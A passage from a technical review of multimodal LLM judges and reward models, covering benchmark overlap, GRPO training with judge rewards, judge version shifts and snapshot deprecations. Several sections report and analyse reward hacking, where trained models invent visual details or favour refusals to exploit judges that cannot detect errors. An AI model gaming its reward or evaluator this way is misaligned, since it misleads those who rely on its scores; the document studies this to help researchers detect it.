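Some of the accuracies in the table are probably too high because the judges' training data overlaps with the test data. Some of VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs come from RLAIF-V, a dataset that Skywork-VL Reward and BaseReward both include in their training. A judge that Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained only on RLAIF-V data scored 92.4% on the benchmark's hallucination pairs but 55.4% on its reasoning pairs.

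A better test of a training judge is to train a model with it. Zhang, Yang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B with eight answers per question and four rewards. The exact-match reward was 1 if the answer matched the known answer and 0 otherwise. The combined reward gave 1 for a match and gave every other answer its BaseReward score, mapped to the range from 0 to 1.

| Reward used in training | MathVista | Hallucination test | LLaVA-Bench | WildVision |
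|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.8 | 43.1 | 82.3 | 48.4 |
| R1-Reward | 61.2 | 44.9 | 82.7 | 51.4 |
| BaseReward | 60.9 | 45.4 | 84.0 | 54.0 |
| Exact match | 63.1 | 46.3 | 80.3 | 46.4 |
| Exact match and BaseReward | 64.3 | 47.5 | 85.0 | 54.0 |

Neither judge improved the model's maths when used alone. Exact matching did, but it made the model worse at open conversation, which LLaVA-Bench and WildVision test. The combination did best or tied for best on all four tests. Under this combination, however, a wrong answer that BaseReward rates at 4 would still earn 0.98, almost as much as a correct one.

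BaseReward beat R1-Reward on seven of the nine measures in the full comparison, mostly by small margins. It also took much less compute. R1-Reward compares answers two at a time, so ranking eight answers, with each pair judged in both orders, took 56 verdicts per question, while BaseReward needed eight. Yet R1-Reward scores more than 9 points higher on Multimodal RewardBench. A developer who chose a training judge by that benchmark would have picked R1-Reward, the slower of the two, and probably ended up with a slightly worse model.

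### When the reward pays for invented detail

Suppose that an extra detail gains an answer g points if the judge believes it and costs c points if the judge recognises it as false. If the judge recognises a share q of false details, inventing one has an expected value of:

(1 − q) × g − q × c

This is positive whenever q is below g/(g + c). If a detail is worth 1 point and a detected error loses 3, inventing details raises the expected score as long as the judge catches fewer than 25% of them. The average q can be misleading, because training will favour the kinds of error that the judge misses most. A judge that is good at spotting invented animals but can't read small signs will teach the model to invent text on signs. *VCap* (2026), which proposes a different caption reward, also argues that a judge can't penalize errors it can't perceive.

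Many judges favor detailed answers. GPT-4o prefers informative ones, and MR. Judge's instructions tell it to prefer the more detailed answer, although they rank accuracy higher. Several papers on training caption models report related problems. *CCCaption* (2026) lists wordy descriptions and severe hallucinations among the side effects of reinforcement learning for captions. According to *CapRL* (2025), some judges reward long captions and others short ones, and either preference can lead a model to exploit the reward. In *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), training with a single score for the whole caption often reduced hallucination by making the model leave out more. A judge that punishes errors more than omissions would have the same effect.

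None of these findings shows how much of the invented content comes from the judge's preference for detail. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites an earlier result that, in text-only training, a reward based purely on length reproduced most of the gain from learning human preferences, and notes that no clean equivalent existed for multimodal models.

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closer to a direct measurement. They trained Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, then judged how many answers exploited the reward instead of doing the task.

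The first reward scored only the form of the answer and favoured refusals. As the 2B model's reward rose, its answers got worse by an average of 0.98 on a 10-point scale, and 42.6% of them exploited the reward. Adding a keyword comparison with a reference answer cut this rate to 25.5%. The researchers then added points for visual evidence, which a program also checked by keywords, and a penalty for hallucination. The rate went back up to 27.7%, and it also rose by 2 to 3 percentage points for the three larger models. A model could earn the extra points by naming things whether or not they were in the image. A good multimodal judge should be harder to fool than a keyword program, but a model can still exploit it in the same way when the judge can't see that a detail is false.

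Larger models exploited the rewards less, but they still exploited them. The 32B model trained with the reference-answer reward improved on average, yet 26.4% of its answers were worse than before reinforcement learning.

Some newer rewards give the judge a narrower task. The judge in *ClaimDiff-RL* lists the differences between a caption and a reference, checks each one against the image and counts the errors in both, so that omissions and inventions are penalized separately. In *CapRL*, a text-only model answers questions about the image using only the caption, so the reward depends on how useful the caption is, whatever its style. However, an invented detail is penalized only if it leads to a wrong answer.

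### Why another judge should grade the trained model

Selection and training favour answers that the judge scores highly, including those it overrates. If the same judge then grades the result, it will overrate them again. In the normal-distribution example, choosing the best of eight answers raises the judge's score by 1.42 standard deviations on average. With a within-prompt correlation of 0.27, real quality rises by only 0.27 × 1.42 = 0.38 standard deviations. A second judge with unrelated errors would not overrate the chosen answers in the same way. Kim cites an experiment in which training against a judge without reference answers raised the judge's pass rate while accuracy stagnated.

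A different judge can still share the first one's preferences. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested this with text. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote answers to 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate copy of a student model on each set. The three models then judged the students against each other. The leakage score measures how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student:

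leakage = (win rate from own judge − average win rate) / average win rate

The published score averages this over the two students in a pair. If each student won 60% of the time under its own judge and 40% under the other judge, the score would be (60 − 50)/50, or 20%.

| Pair of judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
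| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The bias was large in two of the three pairs and grew with the share of training data from the judge. The near-zero scores for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 may mean that neither favours its own student, or that both rate answers similarly. In the second case, replacing one with the other would not provide an independent check. These students imitated a judge's answers rather than training on its rewards, so the size of the effect could differ in reinforcement learning.

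Many multimodal judges are trained on data that GPT models helped produce. GPT-4o produced the labels for LLaVA-Critic and rewrote some of the preferred answers in Skywork-VL Reward's data, and GPT-4V labelled some of the preferences in BaseReward's data. LLaVA-Bench and WildVision also usually use GPT models as judges, so some of BaseReward's gains on those benchmarks may reflect preferences shared by the GPT models that labelled its data and those that judged the answers. The MathVista gains from the combined reward don't have this problem.

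Yao and colleagues' own comparison has a similar weakness. On chart questions, they replaced the keyword check for visual evidence with a multimodal judge, and the share of answers that exploited the reward fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that visual evidence helps when the check is reliable. But they used Qwen3-VL-235B as the judge both in training and in measuring the improvement, so the trained model may partly have learned to satisfy that judge. They also tested the keyword check only on the safety questions, so the difference in questions may partly explain why the keyword check raised the rate and the judge lowered it.

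A developer should therefore keep at least one judge out of training, preferably one from another model family and without links to the training data. Questions with known answers provide a check that doesn't depend on any judge's preferences. For captions and other open answers, people should check a sample against the images before training and at several points during it. If the training judge's scores keep rising while the human ratings stall or fall, further training is probably teaching the model to exploit the judge.

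## Comparing verdicts across versions of the judge

Two versions of a judge can get the same overall score on a test and still behave differently. On MM-JudgeBias, which removes or alters parts of the judge's input, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both averaged 0.869 out of 1. But Gemini 3 Pro was much better at lowering the scores it gave when the image was missing (0.912, up from 0.751) and much worse when the question was missing (0.278, down from 0.535).

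Lee and colleagues ran each judge three times. Individual scores typically varied by less than a point out of ten between runs, which is too little to explain changes this large in the averages. The table shows their results for five pairs of older and newer models. The average covers all nine changes to the input, and 1 is the best result in every column.

| Older → newer judge | Reasoning | Black image | No question | Unrelated image | Average |
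|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro → Gemini 3 Pro | on | 0.751 → 0.912 | 0.535 → 0.278 | 0.904 → 0.955 | 0.869 → 0.869 |
| o3 → GPT-5.1 | on | 0.276 → 0.192 | 0.354 → 0.211 | 0.337 → 0.296 | 0.675 → 0.616 |
| o4-mini → GPT-5 mini | on | 0.141 → 0.112 | 0.446 → 0.236 | 0.184 → 0.185 | 0.654 → 0.613 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite → 2.5 Flash-Lite | off | 0.162 → 0.113 | 0.358 → 0.367 | 0.217 → 0.585 | 0.647 → 0.670 |
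| Qwen2.5-VL-7B → Qwen3-VL-8B | off | 0.141 → 0.336 | 0.188 → 0.266 | 0.277 → 0.622 | 0.539 → 0.738 |

Only the Qwen judge improved on every measure, including the ones not shown. Both of OpenAI's newer models had lower averages than the older ones, mainly because they were less likely to mark an answer down when the question was missing. Gemini Flash-Lite's average barely changed. The newer version detected unrelated images far more often, but it was less stable when the image had only been rotated, recoloured or otherwise altered (0.787, down from 0.862).

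The reasoning setting has to stay the same in these comparisons. Turning reasoning on raised the average for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite from 0.670 to 0.747. Comparing the 2.0 version without reasoning to the 2.5 version with it would show a gain of 0.100, but more than three quarters of that would come from the setting rather than the version.

### Origin, order and resolution

Four studies from July to October 2026 look at version changes in more detail. All four used text judges, so their results don't transfer directly to judges that look at images.

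Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, model the score that version v of a judge gives to an answer x as:

s_v(x) = g_v(w_v · z(x) + b_v)

Here z(x) is a list of the judge's assessments of the answer on separate criteria, such as accuracy and detail. The weights w_v determine how much each criterion counts, b_v is a constant, and g_v is an increasing function that turns the result into the final score. A new version can change any of these:

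- If only b_v changes, the origin of the scale moves and the judge becomes stricter or more lenient with every answer.
- If the relative weights change, some answers swap places.
- If g_v becomes nearly flat, the judge loses resolution and gives almost every answer the same score.

Suppose three captions describe the photo of the dog on the red couch. The old judge weights accuracy at 0.6 and detail at 0.4. The last three columns show three possible new versions of the judge.

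| Caption | Accuracy | Detail | Old judge | Origin moved | Order changed | Resolution lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 9 | 3 | 6.6 | 7.6 | 5.4 | 7 |
| Detailed, with an invented cat | 4 | 9 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7 |
| Detailed and correct | 9 | 8 | 8.6 | 9.6 | 8.4 | 7 |

The version with a new origin adds 1 to every score. Subtracting 1 recovers the old scores, and the ranking is the same.

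The version with a new order swaps the two weights, so the caption with the invented cat now scores higher than the short correct one. No formula can convert the old scores into the new ones, because two captions with the same old score can get different new scores. The old judge gave the short caption 6.6 and would have given the same score to a caption with an accuracy of 5 and a detail of 9. The new judge gives them 5.4 and 7.4 respectively.

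The version without resolution divides each score's distance from 7 by ten and then rounds to the nearest whole number. The scores before rounding are 6.96, 6.90 and 7.16, so all three captions get a 7. The average barely changes, from 7.07 to 7, but the scores can no longer be used to choose a caption.

### Three open-weight upgrades

Zhang and Yang tested three upgrades of open-weight judges, using fixed copies of the weights. The judges scored research proposals based on machine-learning conference submissions from 2022 to 2026, for which reviewers' ratings were available. The comparison used 220 proposals for Qwen and Gemma and 300 for Mistral.

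The table gives the average shift in scores, measured in standard deviations (SD) of the scores. Rank agreement is Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two sets of scores put the proposals in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Each version also scored the proposals a second time, which shows how much the ranking changes without an upgrade.

| Upgrade | Average shift | τ between versions | τ, old version with itself | τ, new version with itself | Tied pairs |
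|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 27B → Qwen 3.6 27B | 0.33 SD more lenient | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 18% |
| Gemma 3 27B → Gemma 4 31B | 0.11 SD stricter | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 86% |

For Qwen, the main change was in the origin. The new version was more lenient, but the rankings from the two versions differed only a little more than two rankings from the same version. Zhang and Yang also report that the best linear formula for converting old scores to new ones removed less than 8% of the spread in the differences for individual proposals. For Qwen, this is weak evidence of reordering because most of the spread was probably noise. When they measured each proposal's difference twice, the two measurements correlated at only 0.25, compared with 0.81 for Gemma.

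The average change in score from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 was small enough to be chance, but the ranking of proposals changed much more than noise would explain. Gemma 4 was 0.80 SD stricter than Gemma 3 on the third of proposals that reviewers rated lowest, but 0.20 SD more lenient on the middle third and 0.43 SD more lenient on the top third. These shifts nearly cancel in the average. A judge that used more of the scale could show the same pattern without changing the order of the proposals, so the lower rank agreement is better evidence that the order changed.

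The new order was probably an improvement. Gemma 4's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' ratings of soundness, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges. The change would still be a problem for a developer who wanted to preserve an old ranking.

The new version of Mistral distinguished less between proposals than the old one did, giving 93% of them the same score. This also explains why its rankings were fairly consistent between runs. The average shift of 0.45 SD describes the change poorly, because a reader could conclude from it that the judge still works and has only become more generous.

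The new Mistral could still assess the proposals. Its written explanations were specific to each one, and when asked only to list defects, it found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones, whereas the old version did not. It failed when turning its assessment into a number. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning partly restored the range of scores. On a set of 48 proposals, the share receiving the most common score fell from about 90% to between 50% and 73%, depending on the temperature. In a separate test on 48 pieces of code, only 31% received the most common score, although the new version was 0.79 SD more lenient than the old one.

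Some of the reordering would have happened without any upgrade, because when a developer picks the top 30% of proposals, running the same version twice already changes part of the selection. The upgrades replaced about another 12% of the selection for Qwen, 35% for Gemma and 14% for Mistral. Zhang and Yang's headline figure for Mistral is a 59% change, but the new version ties so many proposals that the selection depends heavily on how the ties are broken. In their noise analysis, the total for Mistral comes to about 34%.

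They also tested two upgrades of judges that run on a provider's servers. GPT-5.5 was 0.73 SD stricter than GPT-5.4 on the 220 proposals, while DeepSeek V4 Pro was 0.42 SD more lenient than V4 Flash on the set of 48. So newer judges aren't consistently stricter, though developers often assume they are.

### How far the origin can move

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured larger shifts in essay scoring. Twelve judges graded 977 Brazilian practice exam essays three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Five comparisons paired an older model with a newer one from the same company. In the table, a positive shift means the newer judge was more lenient. Weighted kappa measures agreement on the grade itself and penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

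| Upgrade | Shift in points | Correlation with human scores | Weighted kappa with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 → 0.51 | 0.32 → 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 → 0.53 | 0.36 → 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 → 0.56 | 0.36 → 0.35 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 → 0.50 | 0.18 → 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.38 → 0.38 |

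All five shifts were larger than chance would produce. Their direction varied even within one product line, with Sonnet becoming more lenient and then much stricter. If a school switched its judge from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years, scores would fall by 133 points, or 0.74 standard deviations of the human scores, even if students wrote equally well in both years.

The correlations show none of this because adding or subtracting a constant doesn't affect a correlation. Sonnet 4.6 has a slightly higher correlation with human scores than Sonnet 4.5, although its grades are much further from the human ones. Weighted kappa clearly changed in four of the five comparisons, although Sunkavalli had expected it to be unaffected by the shifts too.

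The pattern looks like a constant shift in scores, but the ranking of the essays may also have changed. Two judges can both have a correlation of about 0.5 with human scores and still rank many essays differently. All the judges ran on Amazon's servers, so the shifts could partly come from changes in how Amazon runs the models. Sunkavalli found that lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 moved each judge's average by at most 9 points.

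*Generative Representational Instruction Tuning*, a 2024 paper on training text models, reports an earlier large shift of this kind. Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge lowered the average score for the same answers from 3.36 to 2.48. The paper argues that comparing two answers is more stable than scoring one. Under the model above, this holds for changes of origin, because adding a constant to both scores doesn't affect which is higher. A change in the weights, however, can still change which answer scores higher.

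### Whether newer versions judge better

Yang and colleagues tested judge upgrades mostly on comparisons between two text answers. They followed two upgrade paths that a developer might take, one to larger models of the same generation (Qwen3 1.7B, 4B, 14B and 32B) and the other through successive releases of one product (MiniMax M2, M2.1, M2.5 and M2.7).

Accuracy clearly improved only between Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, and only on two of the three pairwise datasets. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, it rose from 46.3% to 61.7%. On PandaLM, a broader set, the 32B model did no better than the smallest (76.9% and 77.9%). Successive MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 points, and none of the nine differences was statistically significant, even before correcting for the number of tests.

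This doesn't show that the MiniMax releases are interchangeable. On the 419 LLMBar pairs, a change of 2.2 points is about nine pairs. Accuracy would rise by that much if a new version corrected 50 of the old version's errors but got 41 other pairs wrong that the old version had judged correctly.

*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) looked for such losses. The researchers had judges grade how well a passage answers a search query, from 0 to 3, and compared the grades with human ones. They used two fixed sets of instructions. UMBRELA asks for a grade directly, while EXAM has the judge check whether the passage answers a list of questions and derives the grade from the results. The table shows the share of grades that exactly matched the human grade on the 2019 dataset.

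| Upgrade | UMBRELA (direct) | EXAM (list of questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash → 3.5 Flash | 42.7% → 47.6% | 44.8% → 52.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash → 3.7 Flash | 48.3% → 45.0% | 49.8% → 52.6% |
| GPT-4o Mini → GPT-5 Mini | 55.8% → 35.6% | 39.0% → 45.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B → Qwen3 8B | 58.1% → 42.8% | 47.9% → 15.2% |
| Qwen3 8B → Qwen3.5 9B | 42.8% → 36.1% | 15.2% → 56.4% |
| Llama 3 8B → Llama 3.1 8B | 23.0% → 35.9% | 14.1% → 31.1% |

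Gemini Flash-Lite and Llama improved fairly steadily, but the other product lines did not. An upgrade could also help with one set of instructions and hurt with the other. GPT-5 Mini scored 20 points lower than GPT-4o Mini with UMBRELA but 6 points higher with EXAM. Instructions carefully tuned for one version may therefore work poorly with the next.

With UMBRELA, GPT-4o Mini was right and GPT-5 Mini was wrong on 28.0% of the items. Yu and colleagues describe this figure as a share of GPT-4o Mini's correct grades, but it must be a share of all items, since otherwise the overall share of correct grades could not have fallen by 20 points. On that reading, GPT-5 Mini was wrong on nearly half of the items that GPT-4o Mini had graded correctly.

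Even upgrades that improved overall agreement with the human grades introduced new errors. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite matched the human grades more often than version 3.1, but it was wrong on 5.7% of the items that version 3.1 had judged correctly. The smallest highlighted rate of new errors was 2.3%, in the upgrade from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash.

Some of the smaller losses may be noise, but noise can't explain a 20-point drop. Yu and colleagues ran the Gemini Flash judges three times and found that the share of exact matches varied by less than 0.1 points, though they don't report how many individual grades changed.

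Gemini 3.8 Flash compared the written reasoning of older and newer Gemini Flash versions to identify why the newer judges failed. With UMBRELA, the most common cause was giving too much weight to one aspect of the passage (31.3%), which would be a change in the weights in Zhang and Yang's model. With EXAM, 18.3% of the failures had sound reasoning followed by a grade that contradicted it, similar to Mistral's errors in turning an assessment into a number. These labels are only a rough guide because a model from the same family assigned them and people checked just 50.

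### The same multimodal answers under two judges

Several multimodal studies have graded the same answers with more than one version of a judge. The cleanest comparison is in *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation* (2025), which used the May and August 2024 snapshots of GPT-4o with the same instructions. Both snapshots ranked the evaluated models in the same order, but the August scores were about 6% higher. The August snapshot tended to give nearly correct answers a 1.0, while the May snapshot gave them a 0.9. The difference is close to a constant shift, although it mostly affects answers near the top of the scale. The judge compared each answer with a known correct one, so the result is little evidence of how the two snapshots read images.

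*MIA-Bench* (2024), which tests how well multimodal models follow detailed instructions, shows that changing the judge's version can affect category scores more than the total. When the judge changed from the May 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o to the November one, LLaVA-1.5-7B's total score fell from 68.4% to 66.0%, but its grammar score fell from 63.0% to 49.9% and its maths score rose from 42.5% to 51.7%. Some categories seem to have few items, so part of these changes may be noise.

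A newer example is *Omni-Persona* (2026), in which models identify a person from photos, voice recordings and text and then answer questions about that person. The researchers regraded answers from 11 models, using GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge instead of GPT-5.4 mini. The new judge gave most models lower scores and agreed with the old one on 81% to 92% of the answers, depending on the model.

The paper emphasizes the correlation of 0.91 between the two judges' overall rankings. But 48% of the items behind those rankings are unanswerable questions, which a program grades by looking for refusal phrases, so changing the judge can't affect them. On the questions the judge graded, the correlation was only 0.66. It was 0.63 when the researchers switched to Gemini 3.1 Pro instead, so staying with the same provider did little to preserve the ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol is also larger than GPT-5.4 mini, not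 just newer, and 11 models are too few for a precise correlation.

Two judges can also rank models similarly but disagree about the size of the gaps between them. *SpatialChain* (2026) compared judges from two providers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6, on how often models reach a correct answer about spatial relations through unsound reasoning. The rate was higher under GPT-5.6 for all nine models, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.88. The paper concludes that the choice of judge affects the absolute values but not the comparisons, but the increase ranged from 12 to 33 points across models. For example, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL-8B were 1.4 points apart under the Claude judge and 21.5 points apart under GPT-5.6.

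### What carries over from text to images

The three kinds of change can affect any judge that gives scores, whatever it is grading. The multimodal results already include shifts in origin and changes in order. Lost resolution is also a realistic risk, because some early judges rated nearly everything 4 out of 5.

The size and direction of a shift on one task don't predict the shift on another. Mistral's shifts differed in both size and direction between proposals and code, even though both are text tasks. A developer therefore can't use Sunkavalli's 133 points to correct caption scores from Sonnet 4.6, or assume that the newer version will be stricter with captions.

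Images also add a source of change that the model leaves out. The model assumes that both versions assess an answer in the same way, so that z(x) stays fixed and only the way an assessment is turned into a score changes. This assumption was doubtful even for text. Zhang and Yang had a second language model compare the two versions' written explanations for proposals whose score had moved by at least a point. It found essentially the same assessment in 46% of cases for Qwen, 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. In the rest, the two versions had usually found different defects.

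When the task involves images, verdicts can also differ because one version of the judge detects details that the other misses. If the new judge can read small signs and the old one couldn't, captions with invented sign text will lose points while the others keep theirs. This changes the captions' ranking, and no adjustment to the old scores can reproduce the new one, because the old judge gave true and false claims about signs the same credit.

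One of Zhang and Yang's experiments could be adapted to separate the two causes. They gave both versions of a judge the same list of facts about each proposal, in case the newer version knew more. This closed only 0.06 SD of the gap, so differences in knowledge of those facts explained little of it. For images, a researcher could give both versions the same careful description of the picture. If the gap then shrank, much of it probably came from how they read the image. The researcher would also need a control with an irrelevant description of similar length, because irrelevant facts moved the scores in the text experiment about as much as relevant ones.

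Better vision can make a new version both less consistent with the old one and more accurate. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on the reasoning pairs in Multimodal RewardBench 2 was 12.9 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The two must therefore have given different verdicts on at least 12.9% of the pairs, and the newer one was right on more of those. A developer can't tell from the agreement rate which version is right, so they also need human labels for some of the items on which the versions disagree.

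## Fixing the judge's version and reporting the set-up

To compare two versions of a judge, readers need to know which version produced each score. Published scores often leave this unclear. For example, the results table in the VL-RewardBench paper gives GPT-4o an overall accuracy of 65.8% on the benchmark, the abstract gives 65.4%, and Zou and colleagues report 61.12%.

### Three scores for one judge

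The first two figures differ by only about five of the 1,250 pairs, and Li and colleagues don't explain why. The abstract's figure may come from an earlier run, and two runs of the same set-up could easily differ by this much.

Zou and colleagues' figure is 4.7 points below the one in the results table, a difference of about 58 pairs. The two papers describe their set-ups as follows.

| | Li and colleagues | Zou and colleagues |
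|---|---|---|
| Snapshot of GPT-4o | 6 August 2024 | not stated |
| Pairs | 1,250 | 1,247 |
| Labels | original | some corrected by hand, number not stated |
| Criteria for the judge | accuracy, completeness, clarity, relevance | those of *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, including depth and level of detail |
| Votes per pair | five, in random order | not stated |
| Temperature | 0.2 | not stated |

The pairs, labels and prompt differ, and the snapshot, number of votes and temperature may differ too. In Li and colleagues' own tests, GPT-4o's macro average was 60.3% with one vote and 62.4% with five, so using a single vote might explain about two points of the gap.

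The corrected labels probably don't explain GPT-4o's lower score. Most of the benchmark consists of pairs on which four small judges disagreed with the label. When such a label is wrong, a good judge usually loses a point for a correct answer, so correcting the label should raise its score. In Zou and colleagues' test, Llama 3.2 90B's score rose from 56.2% to 59.5%, but GPT-4o's fell. GPT-4o's lead over Llama shrank from 9.6 points to 1.7, so the comparison between the two judges also depends on which paper is used.

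The papers also disagree about at least one original label, on a question about which way to push a red car to bring it closer to an American flag. Zou and colleagues print the pair of answers as an example of a labelling error, with the longer answer marked as the one people preferred. Li and colleagues' appendix marks the shorter answer as better, which is the label Zou and colleagues consider right. The released data may differ from the paper, or someone may have read the preference field backwards.

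The number of pairs behind the 61.12% is uncertain, because no whole number of correct verdicts out of 1,247 pairs gives that figure (762 would give 61.11% and 763 would give 61.19%). The figure may be an average over several runs or may leave out verdicts that a program couldn't read.

A researcher could settle most of this by running the August snapshot with each prompt, once with one vote and once with five. But OpenAI will shut that snapshot down on 14 January 2027.

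### Three degrees of pinning

An alias such as "gpt-4o" does little to identify the judge's version, and a product name does even less. OpenAI (2026) removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but made no change to its programming interface (API) at the time, so developers could still use "GPT-4o" after ordinary users had lost access.

A dated snapshot fixes the model version for as long as the provider keeps it running. *Agent-RewardBench* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 1,136 pairs of actions by AI agents, for example on websites. It lists the snapshots "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" and "claude-3-5-sonnet-20240620", but gives only "gemini-1.5-pro" for Google's model, so readers can't tell which version of Gemini had the highest average (61.6%, against 61.4% for GPT-4o). Li and colleagues do give a date for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but they date Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 22 June 2024, two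 days later than the snapshot in *Agent-RewardBench*. This is probably a slip, and copying the full model name from the code would prevent it.

Researchers can pin a judge most strictly when its weights are open, because they can publish a hash of each weight file, which is a short string computed from the file's contents. Changing even one byte will almost certainly change the hash, so two people with matching hashes have the same parameters. The name of an online repository is not enough, because the owner can upload new files under the same name. Li and colleagues, for example, identify one judge as "Qwen/Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct", which is more like an alias.

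Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave an early warning about changing versions in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In their first draft, its accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that every number in the test was prime, so a model that merely switched its usual answer from "prime" to "not prime" would seem to have lost an ability. A revised test with both kinds of number showed a smaller fall, from 84% to 51%. The share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing also fell, from 52% to 10%, but largely because the June version put formatting marks around the code. The study shows that dated versions differ, but it does not show that a snapshot changes after its release.

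### What a fixed version leaves open

Even with a fixed version, a change to the prompt can alter the scores greatly. In *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, ChatGPT graded the same eight saved outputs under three versions of the judging set-up, and the average scores were 0, 8 and 10 out of 10, though eight outputs is a very small sample. When Sunkavalli reworded the essay-scoring instructions without changing their meaning, the order of the judges from strictest to most lenient stayed much the same in Portuguese (a Kendall's τ of 0.89) but changed considerably in English (0.56).

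Researchers should publish the full text of the prompt and keep their own copy. OpenAI stored reusable prompts for developers, but set 30 November 2026 as the end date for that service and for its hosted evaluation tools.

The parser, the program that extracts the verdict from the judge's text, can also affect results. Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate which of two answers was better, and accuracy rose by as much as 31.7 points between the first round and the final verdict. But when the parser couldn't read a verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A in the first round and kept the previous verdict in later rounds. The program saved neither the raw text nor a record of these failures. Some of the gain may therefore come from judges that wrote readable verdicts only in later rounds, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

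Sunkavalli handled a similar problem better. The essay scale allowed only multiples of 40, so a score of 100 fell halfway between 80 and 120. Sunkavalli changed it to 80 under a rule fixed in advance and kept the original 100 in the published data.

The amount of reasoning is another setting that may not be clear from a model's name. OpenAI's recommended replacement for "gpt-5-pro" is "gpt-6.1-sol" with its reasoning mode set to "pro". Because "pro" is now a separate setting, a paper that gives only the new name will leave it out. Relying on the default is also risky because a provider can choose different defaults for different models.

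For multimodal judges, the record must also cover the image. Many systems shrink large images before the model processes them. Shrinking a photo from 4,000 to 1,000 pixels wide reduces the lettering on a sign from 40 pixels high to 10. The judge may then reject a correct reading of the sign or accept an invented one. Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by resizing the images themselves and publishing the files they sent.

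The same weights can behave differently on different servers. Some hosting companies round the weights to fewer bits to save memory, and software versions differ in how they batch requests and process images. Sunkavalli notes that these differences could shift scores in ways the essay study couldn't distinguish from the effects of the model itself. A hash identifies the files on a researcher's own disk but doesn't prove that a hosting company is running the same files.

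### How long providers keep a snapshot

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster schedule. It promises at least three months for specialised variants, but may retire preview models with only about two weeks' notice.

OpenAI hasn't always kept to this. On 14 October 2026, it announced that the August and November 2024 snapshots of GPT-4o would shut down on 14 January 2027, three months later. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 have the same dates. OpenAI gives no safety or compliance reason in its list. On 30 October, a poster on its developer forum complained that the shutdown comes "without required notice".

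| Snapshot | Shutdown | Time since the date in its name |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 14 January 2027 | 29 months |
| o3-2025-04-16 | 11 December 2026 | 20 months |
| gpt-5-2025-08-07 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |
| gpt-5.1-2025-11-13 | 1 April 2027 | 17 months |
| gpt-5.4-nano-2026-03-17 | 1 April 2027 | 12 months |

These snapshots all have an announced end date, so others of the same age may last longer. Still, a research paper can easily take a year from first experiment to publication, and by then its judge may be about to shut down. OpenAI also shuts down fine-tuned judges on its servers when it shuts down the model they came from.

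Platforms can also retire the same snapshot on different dates. In March 2025, Microsoft planned to retire the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 from its Azure service on 6 June 2025, while OpenAI kept the snapshot until 26 March 2026. Microsoft also planned to upgrade some users of a later GPT-4 preview to GPT-4o automatically. A record should therefore name the snapshot, the platform and the dates of the run.

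Official notices can contain mistakes. In a reply to OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* for 2026, a developer pointed out that the list included the alias "gpt-4-turbo" but not the snapshot it pointed to. The list also gave an October shutdown date for a preview model that had already closed in March. OpenAI's interface now returns the end date for models with a scheduled shutdown, so developers can check it with a program.

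### Benchmarks that have lost their judge

MMHal-Bench used gpt-4-0314 as its judge, which OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists as shut down on 26 March 2026. Researchers can still download the questions and reference answers, but they can no longer get new scores from the original judge through OpenAI. A model released today therefore can't have an MMHal-Bench score that is strictly comparable with those from 2023.

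Some researchers had already switched to GPT-4o, as with MMHALBench-Vision. But in January 2027 OpenAI will close the GPT-4o snapshots on its shutdown list, including the November 2024 snapshot that is MIA-Bench's newer judge, so these judges will need to be replaced too.

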